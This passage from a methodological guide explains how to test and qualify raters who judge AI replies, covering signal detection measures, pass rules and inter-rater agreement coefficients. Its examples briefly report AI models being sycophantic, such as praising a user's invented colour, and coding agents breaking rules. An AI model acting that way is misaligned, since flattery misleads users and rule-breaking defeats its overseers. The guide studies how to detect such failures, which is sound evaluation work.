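A test can start with faultless replies and make them gradually worse until the rater objects. Psychologists have long tested hearing and sight this way, and they know the method has two faults. People who have answered "no" many times in a row tend to keep saying it after the signal has become noticeable, and people who know the signal is coming may report it too early. A rater who has worked out the order could flag every reply from the hundredth on without reading any of them.

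To present replies in random order, the developer chooses how many to include at each level and shuffles them, so the rater can't predict the next one. Raters may still compare each reply with the one before, and a softened warning can look acceptable right after unreserved praise. Giving each rater a different order spreads this effect across the levels. The main drawback is that raters spend a lot of time on replies that are far too easy or too hard to judge, which add little information about the threshold.

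An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each level from the previous answer. In the simplest version, a rater who flags a reply next sees one with a milder defect, and a rater who misses a defect next sees a worse one. Suppose a rater sees levels 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, and misses the defect every time at level 2 and the third time at level 3. The test changes direction at levels 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2, which average 2.6. This rule settles around the level that the rater flags half the time, and here it takes only ten replies. Later methods use more of the rater's answers. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes QUEST, which presents each new stimulus at the current best estimate of the threshold.

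Adaptive tests work better with tones than with business plans. Two tones of the same loudness are interchangeable, but two level 3 replies may differ a lot in how easy the flaw is to notice, so a result from ten replies depends on which ten the rater saw. The developer would also have to write a reply at every level for every business plan in the test, because nobody knows in advance which level will be needed. And because the simple version contains no faultless replies, a rater who flags everything would go straight to level 1, stay there, and seem to have an excellent threshold.

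Showing replies in random order, with many faultless ones included, is the safer way to decide whether a rater qualifies. A short adaptive test could still help choose how hard a rater's first training examples should be.

### The threshold curve

Suppose a rater takes a test before training, with 40 replies at each of six levels, shown in random order. All figures for this rater are invented. Each block in the last column stands for two flagged replies.

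| Severity level | Flagged, of 40 | Rate | 95% interval | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10% | 4% to 23% | ██ |
| 1 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% | ███ |
| 2 | 14 | 35% | 22% to 50% | ███████ |
| 3 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% | █████████████ |
| 4 | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% | ██████████████████ |
| 5 | 39 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% | ███████████████████▌ |

The rate passes 50% between levels 2 and 3, so the detection threshold lies there. A straight line between the two rates crosses 50% exactly halfway, but this doesn't justify reporting a threshold of 2.5 if the levels are only ranked, because "halfway" requires a known distance between them. If paired comparisons have put level 2 at 1.10 logits and level 3 at 3.30, the threshold is about 2.20 logits. The developer can check this by testing the rater on replies that the same comparisons placed midway between the two levels. The rater should flag about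 half of them.

A rater's detection rate may not rise with every level of severity, because a more severe failure can be better hidden. If the rate falls from one level to the next, the rater has no single threshold, and the developer should report the rate at each level instead.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For a rate p from n replies, they run from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width:

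centre = (p + k²/2n) / (1 + k²/n)

half-width = k/(1 + k²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)

For a 95% interval, k is 1.96. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends this formula for small samples because the usual one, p ± k√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when the rate is 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that Wilson intervals work well with little data. The slightly wider interval given earlier for 4 false alarms in 40 comes from the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method.

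With 40 replies per level, the true rate at level 2 or level 3 could be about 50%, so the threshold could be at either. Even this rough result takes a rater 20 hours, at five minutes for each of the 240 plans and replies. A developer would probably measure the full curve for a group of raters, with each judging part of the set, and give individuals a shorter test.

### Better detection or a greater readiness to flag

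After training, the same rater takes a second test on new plans and flags 35 of 40 level 3 replies, up from 26. The hit rate has risen from 65% to 87.5%, but the rater also flags 12 of the 40 faultless replies, up from 4.

Signal detection theory separates the two possible explanations. It assumes that each reply gives the rater an impression of how faulty it is. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for faulty replies than for faultless ones. The rater flags a reply when the impression passes some line. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

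d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the rater needs a lot of evidence before flagging, and a negative c means that the rater flags readily.

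| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at level 3 | 65% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 0.39 − (−1.28) = 1.67 | 1.15 − (−0.52) = 1.67 |
| c | 0.45 | −0.31 |
| Correct judgements, of 80 | 62 | 63 |

On these figures, the rater is no better at telling level 3 replies from faultless ones and has only become more willing to flag replies. That may still be useful. If the two kinds of reply are equally common, the change helps as long as a miss is at least 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm, though that threshold is much higher when defects are rare. But the developer could perhaps have got the same result by telling the rater to flag more, without seven hours of training.

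The threshold is just as easy to misread, because it can fall even when the rater has learned nothing. If the rater's sensitivity stayed the same at every level while the false-alarm rate rose to 30%, the detection rates at levels 1 and 2 would rise to about 39% and 64%. This would move the 50% point from between levels 2 and 3 to between levels 1 and 2.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by defining the threshold as the signal strength at which d′ reaches 1. At that strength, a person with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% reports the signal 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% reports it 77% of the time. For the rater in the example, d′ is 0.90 at level 2 and 1.67 at level 3, so this threshold is probably only a little above level 2, and it would stay there if only the rater's criterion changed.

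Lesmes and colleagues also built an adaptive test that estimates sensitivity and criterion together. After each answer, the test updates the probabilities of different thresholds and criteria, then presents the signal likely to narrow them down most. About 25 trials were enough to estimate a threshold to within a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 (one standard deviation). The method relies on a formula for how sensitivity grows with the signal's contrast, and there is no such formula for a graded series of replies.

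Another way to reduce the influence of the criterion is to show two replies to the same plan and ask which is faulty, but a rater at work usually sees only one reply, and a plain warning in one would make its absence from the other easier to notice. Lesmes and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, for the same number of trials, yes-or-no thresholds vary only 25% to 50% as much as forced-choice ones.

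With 40 replies of each kind in each test, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.9 to +0.9, so the rater's sensitivity may have risen or fallen by a fair amount. The change in c is −0.76, with an interval from about −1.2 to −0.3, so the rater almost certainly became more willing to flag replies. To learn whether the training improves sensitivity, the developer needs to average over many raters.

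### Training that only shifts the criterion

The online game Bad News trains people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it themselves. In the first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before. The lower ratings could mean that players had become better at spotting fake news, or that they had come to distrust all news. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the available data that separated the two effects. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical without getting better at telling true news from false.

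Both exceptions had flaws. In one, people already rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before playing. In the other, 1,002 participants in India saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the second study with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no improvement in discrimination and no clear change in scepticism. Each set had only two true headlines and six fake ones, which makes individual scores crude, and some recent experiments by other teams did find small improvements. Still, a developer should copy the swap by giving half the raters test A before training and test B afterwards, and the other half the reverse.

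When people actually get better at detecting something, hits usually rise without a matching rise in false alarms. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* reports this pattern in children. Over the course of the game, their hit rate rose from 74% to 82% and their false-alarm rate fell from 41% to 32%, so their average d′ rose from 0.88 to 1.43. These scores came from the game, so they don't show that the skill carried over to anything else.

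Accuracy alone can hide a change in the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about people who decide with the help of AI, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an example among AI judges in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models rejected 60% of the correct recommendations when these came with a long account of the checks behind them, and 39% when there was no account. The models caught nearly all the errors either way. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could look like a loss of skill.

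Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity held steady and only the criterion moved. The evidence for steady sensitivity is weak because, with hit rates this close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the correction used. A correction is needed because z is infinite at a rate of 100%. The usual one adds half a flagged item to the count and one item to the total, so 40 out of 40 becomes 40.5 out of 41. A test in which raters catch everything has the same weakness, which is another reason to put most of the faulty replies near the onset.

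### A curve from an AI judge

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, reports figures that closely resemble a threshold curve for sycophancy, but they come from an AI judge rather than human raters. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 8,830 responses by eight Gemini variants to prompts that invited sycophancy. It scored each response three times, from 1 to 5, for sycophancy and separately for refusal. The table shows how often the judge counted a response as a failure when giving a yes-or-no verdict.

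| Judge's average sycophancy score | Responses | Verdict "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 6,429 | 0.30% |
| 2 to below 3 | 395 | 4.30% |
| 3 to below 4 | 1,760 | 6.31% |
| 4 or above | 246 | 95.94% |

The judge noticed some sycophancy in the moderate responses, since it gave them their moderate scores itself. Their passing verdicts therefore don't show that it overlooks moderate sycophancy or that its threshold is just below 4. The verdicts came from the refusal scores. A response failed if the judge decided, in most of its three votes, that the model had carried out the request instead of refusing or redirecting it. When one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", the model called the user a visionary. The judge gave this response the top score for sycophancy, but the verdict was a pass. Keough does not call such results detection failures, because the verdict measures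 something else.

The severity bands are also less finely graded than they appear. The scoring guide described only scores 1, 3 and 5, and the judge gave a 2 or 4 in about 2% of its votes in a sample of 1,200 responses. Many averages between 2 and 3 may reflect split votes rather than mild sycophancy. When Keough compared four AI judges on the same sample, their highest and lowest average scores differed by 0.14 in the bottom band, 1.39 and 1.66 in the two middle bands, and 0.63 in the top band. The human check was too weak to settle which scores were right because the five raters included Keough and three relatives.

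A developer who wants a threshold curve that measures detection should have people other than the raters assign the severity levels, and should ask the raters about the defect itself. For the meal-box plan, asking whether the reply is "acceptable" would produce a curve, but the developer couldn't tell whether raters had missed the understated loss or had noticed it and thought it acceptable.

### A rule for qualifying

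A pass rule needs a minimum hit rate at a stated level and a maximum false-alarm rate. For example, a rater might have to flag at least 80% of level 3 replies and at most 15% of faultless ones. With 40 replies of each kind, that means at least 32 hits and at most 6 false alarms. The rater in the example fails before training because of too many misses and after training because of too many false alarms. Moving the criterion wouldn't help, because meeting both limits requires a d′ of at least about 1.88.

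A minimum d′ would not be enough by itself, because it could let through raters that few developers would want. A rater who catches 30% of faulty replies and flags 1% of faultless ones has a d′ of 1.80, and so does a rater who catches 99% and flags 70%.

The level in the rule should be the mildest one at which missing the defect would matter in use. Nearly everyone would pass at level 5 and fail at level 1. All 40 faulty replies should be at the chosen level. A set spread over six levels, with four replies at level 3, works for estimating a group's curve but not for qualifying one person.

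The two limits depend on how serious each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues weight each error rate by the seriousness of the error and add the results. In their experiment, the most elaborate accounts slightly reduced missed errors but greatly increased false alarms, so they were worthwhile only if a miss was about 15 times as serious as a false alarm.

Even with sensible limits, luck plays a large part in a test of this size. These are the chances of passing for three raters with known true rates, assuming that their judgements are independent:

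| True hit rate at level 3 | True false-alarm rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89% |
| 80% | 15% | 36% |
| 70% | 20% | 3% |

The test separates good raters from poor ones fairly well, but it is unfair to a rater who exactly meets the standard. A stricter rule could require the whole 95% interval to be on the right side of each limit, so a rater would need at least 37 hits and at most one false alarm. The good rater in the first row would pass only about 3% of the time, so this rule is too strict to be useful with 40 replies of each kind.

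A better compromise is to give raters near either limit a second test on new plans and add the two results together. If each attempt counted separately, the borderline rater in the second row would have a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A second test of 80 replies takes another six hours or more, so a developer should reserve it for close cases.

### A kind of failure absent from training

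Some test plans have a fifth kind of flaw, such as a product that spoils before it reaches the customer, to test whether raters have learned anything more general than the four kinds in the training plans. About ten of the 40 faulty replies in a rater's test answer these plans. If the rater catches seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 40% to 89%, which is too wide to judge an individual rater.

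The developer therefore has to combine results from many raters and many plans. Ten raters judging the same 20 plans provide less information than judgements of 200 different plans, because one unusually easy plan affects every rater's score. Keough's 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts, and Keough estimated that they provided as much information as about 1,716 independent responses.

Suppose the group catches 85% of the familiar kinds of flaw at level 3 and 60% of the new kind, with the same false-alarm rate for both. The training may not have carried over, or the new plans may be harder. The developer can separate the two explanations by splitting the raters in half and leaving a different kind of flaw out of each half's training. One half trains without seeing a product that spoils, the other without seeing a missing licence, and both are tested on all the kinds. Each of these two flaws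 is then familiar to some raters and new to others.

*The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up* compared trained and untrained listeners on familiar and new sounds. The trained listeners were much better at noticing changes, with an average d′ of 3.61 against 1.95, and their advantage was not reliably smaller for the new sounds. With only 20 listeners, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in that advantage between familiar and new sounds.

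The wording of a failure can be new too. If every faulty training reply softened the warning, left it out or praised the price, a rater may not recognise a reply that states the loss exactly and then explains it away: "You lose $3 on every box, but higher volume will soon fix that." Selling more boxes at that price would increase the loss. The people who rank the replies would have to compare this one with the others to give it a severity level. If trained raters accept many such replies, the developer should add the pattern to the training and write a different pattern for the next test.

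## Measuring agreement between raters

The qualifying test compares raters with reference labels, but outputs from ordinary use usually have none, so developers give the same outputs to several raters and measure how much the raters agree. The result depends on which agreement coefficient the developers use, how common the defect is and where on the scale the disagreements fall.

### Agreement with whom

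A developer can compare a rater's judgements with another rater's, with the same rater's on a second pass, or with the reference labels. Raters who agree with one another and with themselves can still be wrong. Suppose a test has 100 replies to business plans, of which 50 understate the fatal flaw, and half of the replies in each group contain compliments. (The figures for business plans in this section are again invented.) Two raters have learned to flag only compliments. They will agree with each other on nearly every reply and repeat their judgements a month later, but they will match the reference labels only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

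*Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI judges that choose the better of two answers. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first gives the same verdicts every time. The study found that a judge's agreement with itself can exceed 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when the order of the answers severely biases its choices.

Self-agreement is still useful for explaining why two raters disagree. If each rater makes a random slip on 5% of replies, each will agree with their own earlier judgements about 90% of the time, and two raters who share a standard will agree with each other equally often. If they agree with themselves 90% of the time but with each other only 75% of the time, they are applying different standards, and the leader should find out how those standards differ. Because raters remember written replies, they should wait several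 weeks before judging the same replies again, and the old replies should be mixed with new ones.

More experienced raters don't always agree with each other more. In *The influence of listener experience, measurement scale and speech task*, Alves, Almeida and colleagues (2024) had 22 listeners rate how severely 44 voices deviated from normal. The group that agreed most about overall severity was four speech therapists with less than five years' experience, ahead of four voice specialists with more than ten years' experience. This may be because the less experienced therapists had all taken the same 12-hour course, while the specialists had trained in different methods. The groups were very small, though, and the higher agreement doesn't show that the less experienced therapists were more accurate.

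### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same judgement. Its weakness is that raters who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own overall flagging rate but chose which outputs to flag at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

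Here are two sets of 100 replies, each judged by the same two raters:

| | Common defect | Rare defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 46 | 2 |
| Only rater A flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 46 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

For the common defect, each rater flags half the replies, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.42/0.5 = 0.84. For the rare defect, each flags 6 in 100, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. The raters exceeded chance by 3.3 of a possible 11.3 percentage points, so kappa is 0.29.

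Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa a paradox. Here the low kappa is important to the developer because it reflects how rarely the raters agreed on which replies had the rare defect. At least one rater flagged ten replies in the rare set, and both flagged only two of those. In the common set, at least one rater flagged 54 replies, and both flagged 46 of those. Their 92% agreement on the rare defect comes almost entirely from replies that both passed.

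The low kappa is also imprecise because it depends on those ten replies. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.65, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the common defect.

Larger samples can show the same pattern. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small language models judge whether a medical chatbot's answers told patients to get laboratory tests or see a specialist. Nearly all the verdicts were "no". One pair of judges agreed on 97.58% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, meaning they had no detectable agreement about which answers deserved a "yes". Another pair agreed on slightly fewer answers, 96.24%, but had a kappa of 0.375.

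Kappa can even fall below zero when agreement is almost complete. If two raters each flag one reply out of the same 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of the replies and kappa is −0.01. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, an AI judge's kappa with human annotators was −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation, but 0.85 for violations that involved reading files.

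### The same raters at a different base rate

Kappa can drop from one set of outputs to another even if the raters haven't gotten worse. Suppose two raters each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and make their errors independently.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies each rater flags | 45% | 11.4% |
| Percent agreement | 75% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.10 |

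When the share of faulty replies drops to 2%, percent agreement goes up and kappa falls by four-fifths, though neither rater has changed. Most flags are now false alarms, and two raters seldom raise the same false alarm by chance. The lower kappa correctly reflects that a flag from one rater is a poor guide to whether the other would flag the same reply. A developer can use kappa to judge whether training worked only if the tests before and after training have the same share of faulty replies.

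Some researchers avoid the problem by replacing kappa with an adjusted version. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often. For a yes-or-no judgement it is twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it is 0.84 for both sets of 100 replies above. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, gives the version for k categories:

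PABAK = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Gwet's AC1, another alternative, uses an estimate of chance agreement that is small when one answer dominates. Its value is 0.84 for the common defect and 0.91 for the rare one.

These coefficients are stable, but they can be high even when raters are guessing. If two raters each flagged 6 of 100 replies at random, they would agree on about 89% of the replies. Kappa would be about 0, while PABAK would be 0.77 and AC1 would be 0.87. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement, so these raters would meet its threshold without reading the replies. PABAK adds no information to percent agreement.

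Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when judgements are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because unbalanced judgements were expected. For raters whose job is to find rare failures, kappa is the better choice because they can't raise it by passing everything. But the four counts are better than any coefficient, because they show how many flagged replies the result depends on.

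The developer can also measure agreement on a set of replies in which half are faulty. With such a set, 100 replies are enough for a reasonably precise kappa. This tests whether the raters share a standard, but it doesn't predict how often they will agree in ordinary use.

### Disagreement in one direction

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on AI judges. The coefficient used varied with the kind of judgement, and the papers rarely explained how they handled ties, invalid outputs or cases that the judge declined to assess. For yes-or-no judgements, five common coefficients (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient) are always equal. Reporting several of them makes one result look like several, so a developer should report at most one of them.

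Cohen's kappa equals phi when both raters flag the same share of outputs, and it moves closer to zero than phi as those shares diverge. A gap between the two therefore shows that one rater flags more than the other. But neither coefficient shows which rater that is, because swapping the raters' results leaves both unchanged, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the table of counts.

*BAIT* (2026), a study of wording that triggers cognitive biases in news readers, shows why it helps to report how many items each rater marked alongside kappa. Two annotators judged 50 articles for negativity bias, and their kappa was 0.47, which looks mediocre. One had marked 24 articles and the other 11. With those totals, 0.47 is the highest possible kappa, and it occurs only if the annotator who marked 24 articles also marked all 11 of the other's. The two therefore differed only in how much negativity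 it took to mark an article, and had no conflicting views about which articles were worse.

For the business plans, a leader could address a difference in strictness by discussing replies near the boundary or by estimating each rater's strictness with the Rasch model described earlier. If the kappa were 0.47 because each rater had flagged a dozen replies that the other passed, adjusting for strictness wouldn't help, since the raters would be looking for different things.

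### Several raters and missing judgements

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by averaging over pairs of raters. If two of three raters flag a reply and the third passes it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that reply is one third. Observed agreement is the average over all replies, and chance agreement comes from the whole group's flagging rate. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of judgements for every reply.

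Krippendorff's alpha also works when some replies have more judgements than others, as often happens when raters fall ill or share out the work. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For yes-or-no judgements with no missing ratings, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical, so there is no need to report both. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that with three raters, 100 outputs and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by 0.0013.

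A single figure for the group can hide a pair that disagrees. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) had three people decide whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, with a different set of 40 articles for each pair:

| Pair | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 92.5% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
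| 2 and 3 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| All pairs together | 87.5% | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.85 |

Annotators 1 and 2 might have different standards, but each agreed well with annotator 3, and the 40 articles they both judged may have been harder. If all three had judged the same 120 articles, differences in difficulty could not explain the result. The intervals are also wide, because 40 articles are too few to measure one pair's agreement precisely.

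Pooling several defects into one agreement figure causes the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which raters judge a common, easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and a rare, hard one with a kappa of 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.55, while putting all the judgements into one table gives about 0.85. A developer who uses separate scales for understating a flaw, flattery and false claims should report agreement on each.

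Raters sometimes can't judge an output, for example because they don't know whether a business needs a licence. The developer can exclude those judgements, count them as "not flagged", or treat "can't judge" as a third answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example table of 100 judgements, kappa is 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37 respectively. The differences can be much larger, and excluding difficult outputs usually makes raters seem to agree more than they do. The report should therefore include the share of outputs that raters declined to judge.

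### Agreement about severity levels

On a severity scale, some disagreements are worse than others. A reply that one rater puts at level 1 and another at level 2 needs less discussion than one they put at levels 0 and 3. Cohen's kappa ignores this difference and counts only exact matches. Weighted kappa takes account of it by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the levels:

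weighted κ = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance

With quadratic weights, the usual choice, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

Suppose two raters grade the same 100 replies from level 0 to level 3. Each uses every level 25 times, and they agree exactly on 60 replies. Chance agreement is 25%, so the ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47. If the raters assigned levels at random in these proportions, the average squared distance between their levels would be 2.5.

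- If all 40 disagreements are one level apart, the average observed penalty is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.5 = 0.84.
- If 20 are one level apart and 20 are three levels apart, the average observed penalty is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.0. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 2.0/2.5 = 0.20.

Ordinary kappa is 0.47 both times. Weighted kappa also depends on the choice of weights. Linear weights, which set the penalty equal to the distance between ratings, give 0.68 and 0.36. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless its weights are reported. Quadratic weights also assume equal steps between levels, which paired comparisons may have shown to be false.

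Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered levels that suits groups with missing judgements. Its value is often close to that of weighted kappa. In *RECOM* (2026), three AI judges scored how faithful 10,000 answers were. Their ordinal alpha was 0.85, and the quadratic-weighted kappas for the three pairs of judges ranged from 0.80 to 0.88.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100 or positions on a scale with measured spacing. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

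ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance comes from some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and residual variance is everything left over. If the three variances are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the ICC is 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

Researchers use several versions of the ICC. One leaves out the rater variance and measures only whether raters place outputs in the same relative positions, which gives 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Another measures the reliability of the average of several raters' scores. With three raters, the rater and residual variances shrink to a third, and the ICC rises to 0.82. If each output will get one rater and the developer will apply a fixed cut-off, the value to report is 0.60, which includes the rater variance, because a consistently strict rater would fail more outputs.

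Like kappa, the ICC depends on which outputs are rated. If the developer used only replies near levels 1 and 2, and the output variance fell to 0.3, the same raters would have an ICC of 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. The study of harassing comments described earlier reached its ICC of 0.97 more easily because it had kept only mild and severe comments.

| Measure | What it corrects for | Data it takes | When to choose it |
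|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | Any categories | Always, beside another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance, at each rater's own rates | Two raters, categories | Two raters who flag or pass |
| Fleiss' kappa | Chance, at the group's rates | The same number of judgements for every output | Three or more raters, no gaps |
| Weighted kappa | Chance and the size of disagreements | Two raters, ordered levels | Severity levels |
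| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance and, if wanted, the size of disagreements | Any number of raters, gaps allowed | Shared or incomplete work |
| Intraclass correlation | Differences between raters, in the version for absolute agreement | Numerical scores | Scales with roughly equal steps |

None of these measures, applied to whole outputs, shows whether raters agree about where in a long output the defect begins.

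### The line between faultless and mildly faulty

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored sycophancy in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A score of 1 is a pass. A 2 is a limited failure that would disappear if the model had dropped or repaired one clause, a 3 is a failure that changes what the reply does, and a 4 is a failure that is central or persists. To separate 2 from 3, raters imagine deleting the sentence that most favours the user. If the recommendation stays the same, the score is 2. The team separately scored whether the model accurately acknowledged the user's feelings.

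Three trained annotators rated the conversations, which gave 150 pairs of ratings:

| | Sycophancy | Acknowledging feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Within one level | 91.9% | 95.3% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Annotators gave exactly the same score only 53–55% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues call the ordinal agreement strong, since annotators who differed were nearly always one point apart. But the scale has only four levels, so two people choosing at random, with each level equally likely, would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

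The larger problem is that a difference of one level can be the difference between pass and fail. Take the earlier example of 100 replies with 60 exact matches and 40 disagreements of one level. Exact agreement, agreement within one level and weighted kappa stay at 60%, 100% and 0.84 wherever those 40 disagreements lie. Agreement about whether a reply is faulty at all does not:

| Where the 40 disagreements lie | Agreement on faultless or faulty | Kappa for that judgement |
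|---|---|---|
| All between levels 1 and 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Half between 0 and 1, half between 2 and 3 | 80% | 0.47 |
| All between levels 0 and 1 | 60% | −0.07 |

In the bottom row, the raters agree slightly less often than chance would predict on the distinction that matters most, but a reader who saw only the weighted kappa would think they agreed well.

*FIGS* counts every score of 2 or more as a failure, so its failure rates depend on the boundary between 1 and 2. It doesn't report human agreement at that boundary, but other figures suggest it was weak. Annotators also listed the rules that a model had broken. For sycophancy, their lists overlapped by 0.229 on average, where 1 means identical lists, excluding pairs in which neither annotator found a broken rule. When both annotators had given the same score, the average overlap was 0.828. If both averages come from the same set of pairs,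 annotators gave the same score in at most 0.229/0.828, or 28%, of the pairs where at least one saw a failure. Most of their exact agreement must have been about conversations that both passed.

Moving the boundary also changes which models look worse. Under the standard instructions, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed 59.7% of the sycophancy scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 53.8%. If only scores of 3 and 4 counted, Kimi K3 would fail 17.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol 20.8%. (An AI judge assigned these scores.)

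A developer should therefore report agreement at the boundary between levels 0 and 1 separately, giving the four counts, the kappa and the share of outputs that each rater passed. If the qualifying rule concerns level 3, the developer should report agreement at the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in the same way. Raters who agree on severity but not on the boundary between levels 0 and 1 need more practice with softened warnings and faultless replies, and little more with gross failures.

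Pulipaka and colleagues also compared their AI judge with the median of the three annotators' sycophancy scores and found a weighted kappa of 0.75, above the 0.60 between annotators. The higher kappa doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a person, because a median of three scores contains less random error than a single score, and any competent rater will tend to agree with it more. On a separate test set labeled by one annotator, the judge's kappa was 0.63.

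### Cut-offs such as 0.6

Many papers treat a kappa of about 0.6 as good enough. This threshold comes from verbal labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, while admitting that their divisions were arbitrary. Later authors have applied the labels inconsistently. *MentalMARBERT* (2026) calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) calls anything above 0.6 "almost perfect" but then describes its own 0.68 as "substantial". Liu and colleagues use 0.60 as their minimum but note that many texts set it at 0.80.

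No such number transfers between tasks, because the same raters get different values when the task changes. In the examples above, a lower base rate reduced the value for two unchanged raters from 0.49 to 0.10, and different weights raised it for one set of ratings from 0.47 to 0.84. The number of rating levels can also matter. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a kappa between two annotators of 0.68 on a yes-or-no judgement and 0.54 on a five-level scale.

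*Judge's Verdict* (2025) offers a better standard, based on how well people agree with one another. People's average kappa on the task was 0.801, and the paper called an AI judge humanlike if its average agreement with people was within one standard deviation of theirs. A developer could likewise have several experts judge the replies to business plans, then check whether the newly trained raters agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another on the same replies. The experts' own kappa belongs in the report, because they set a poor standard if they disagree a lot.

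The developer also has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable in practice. Suppose one rater passes 90% of a model's replies and another passes 80% of the same ones. If the release rule requires 85%, the result depends on which rater scored the replies, whatever their kappa, but the difference may not matter if the rule requires only 50%.

### When raters should disagree

So far a disagreement has counted as an error by someone. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that this is right for some tasks and wrong for others. They distinguish three kinds, following Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999):

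- Some tasks concern content that anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document. Disagreement is noise, and the developer should remove it.
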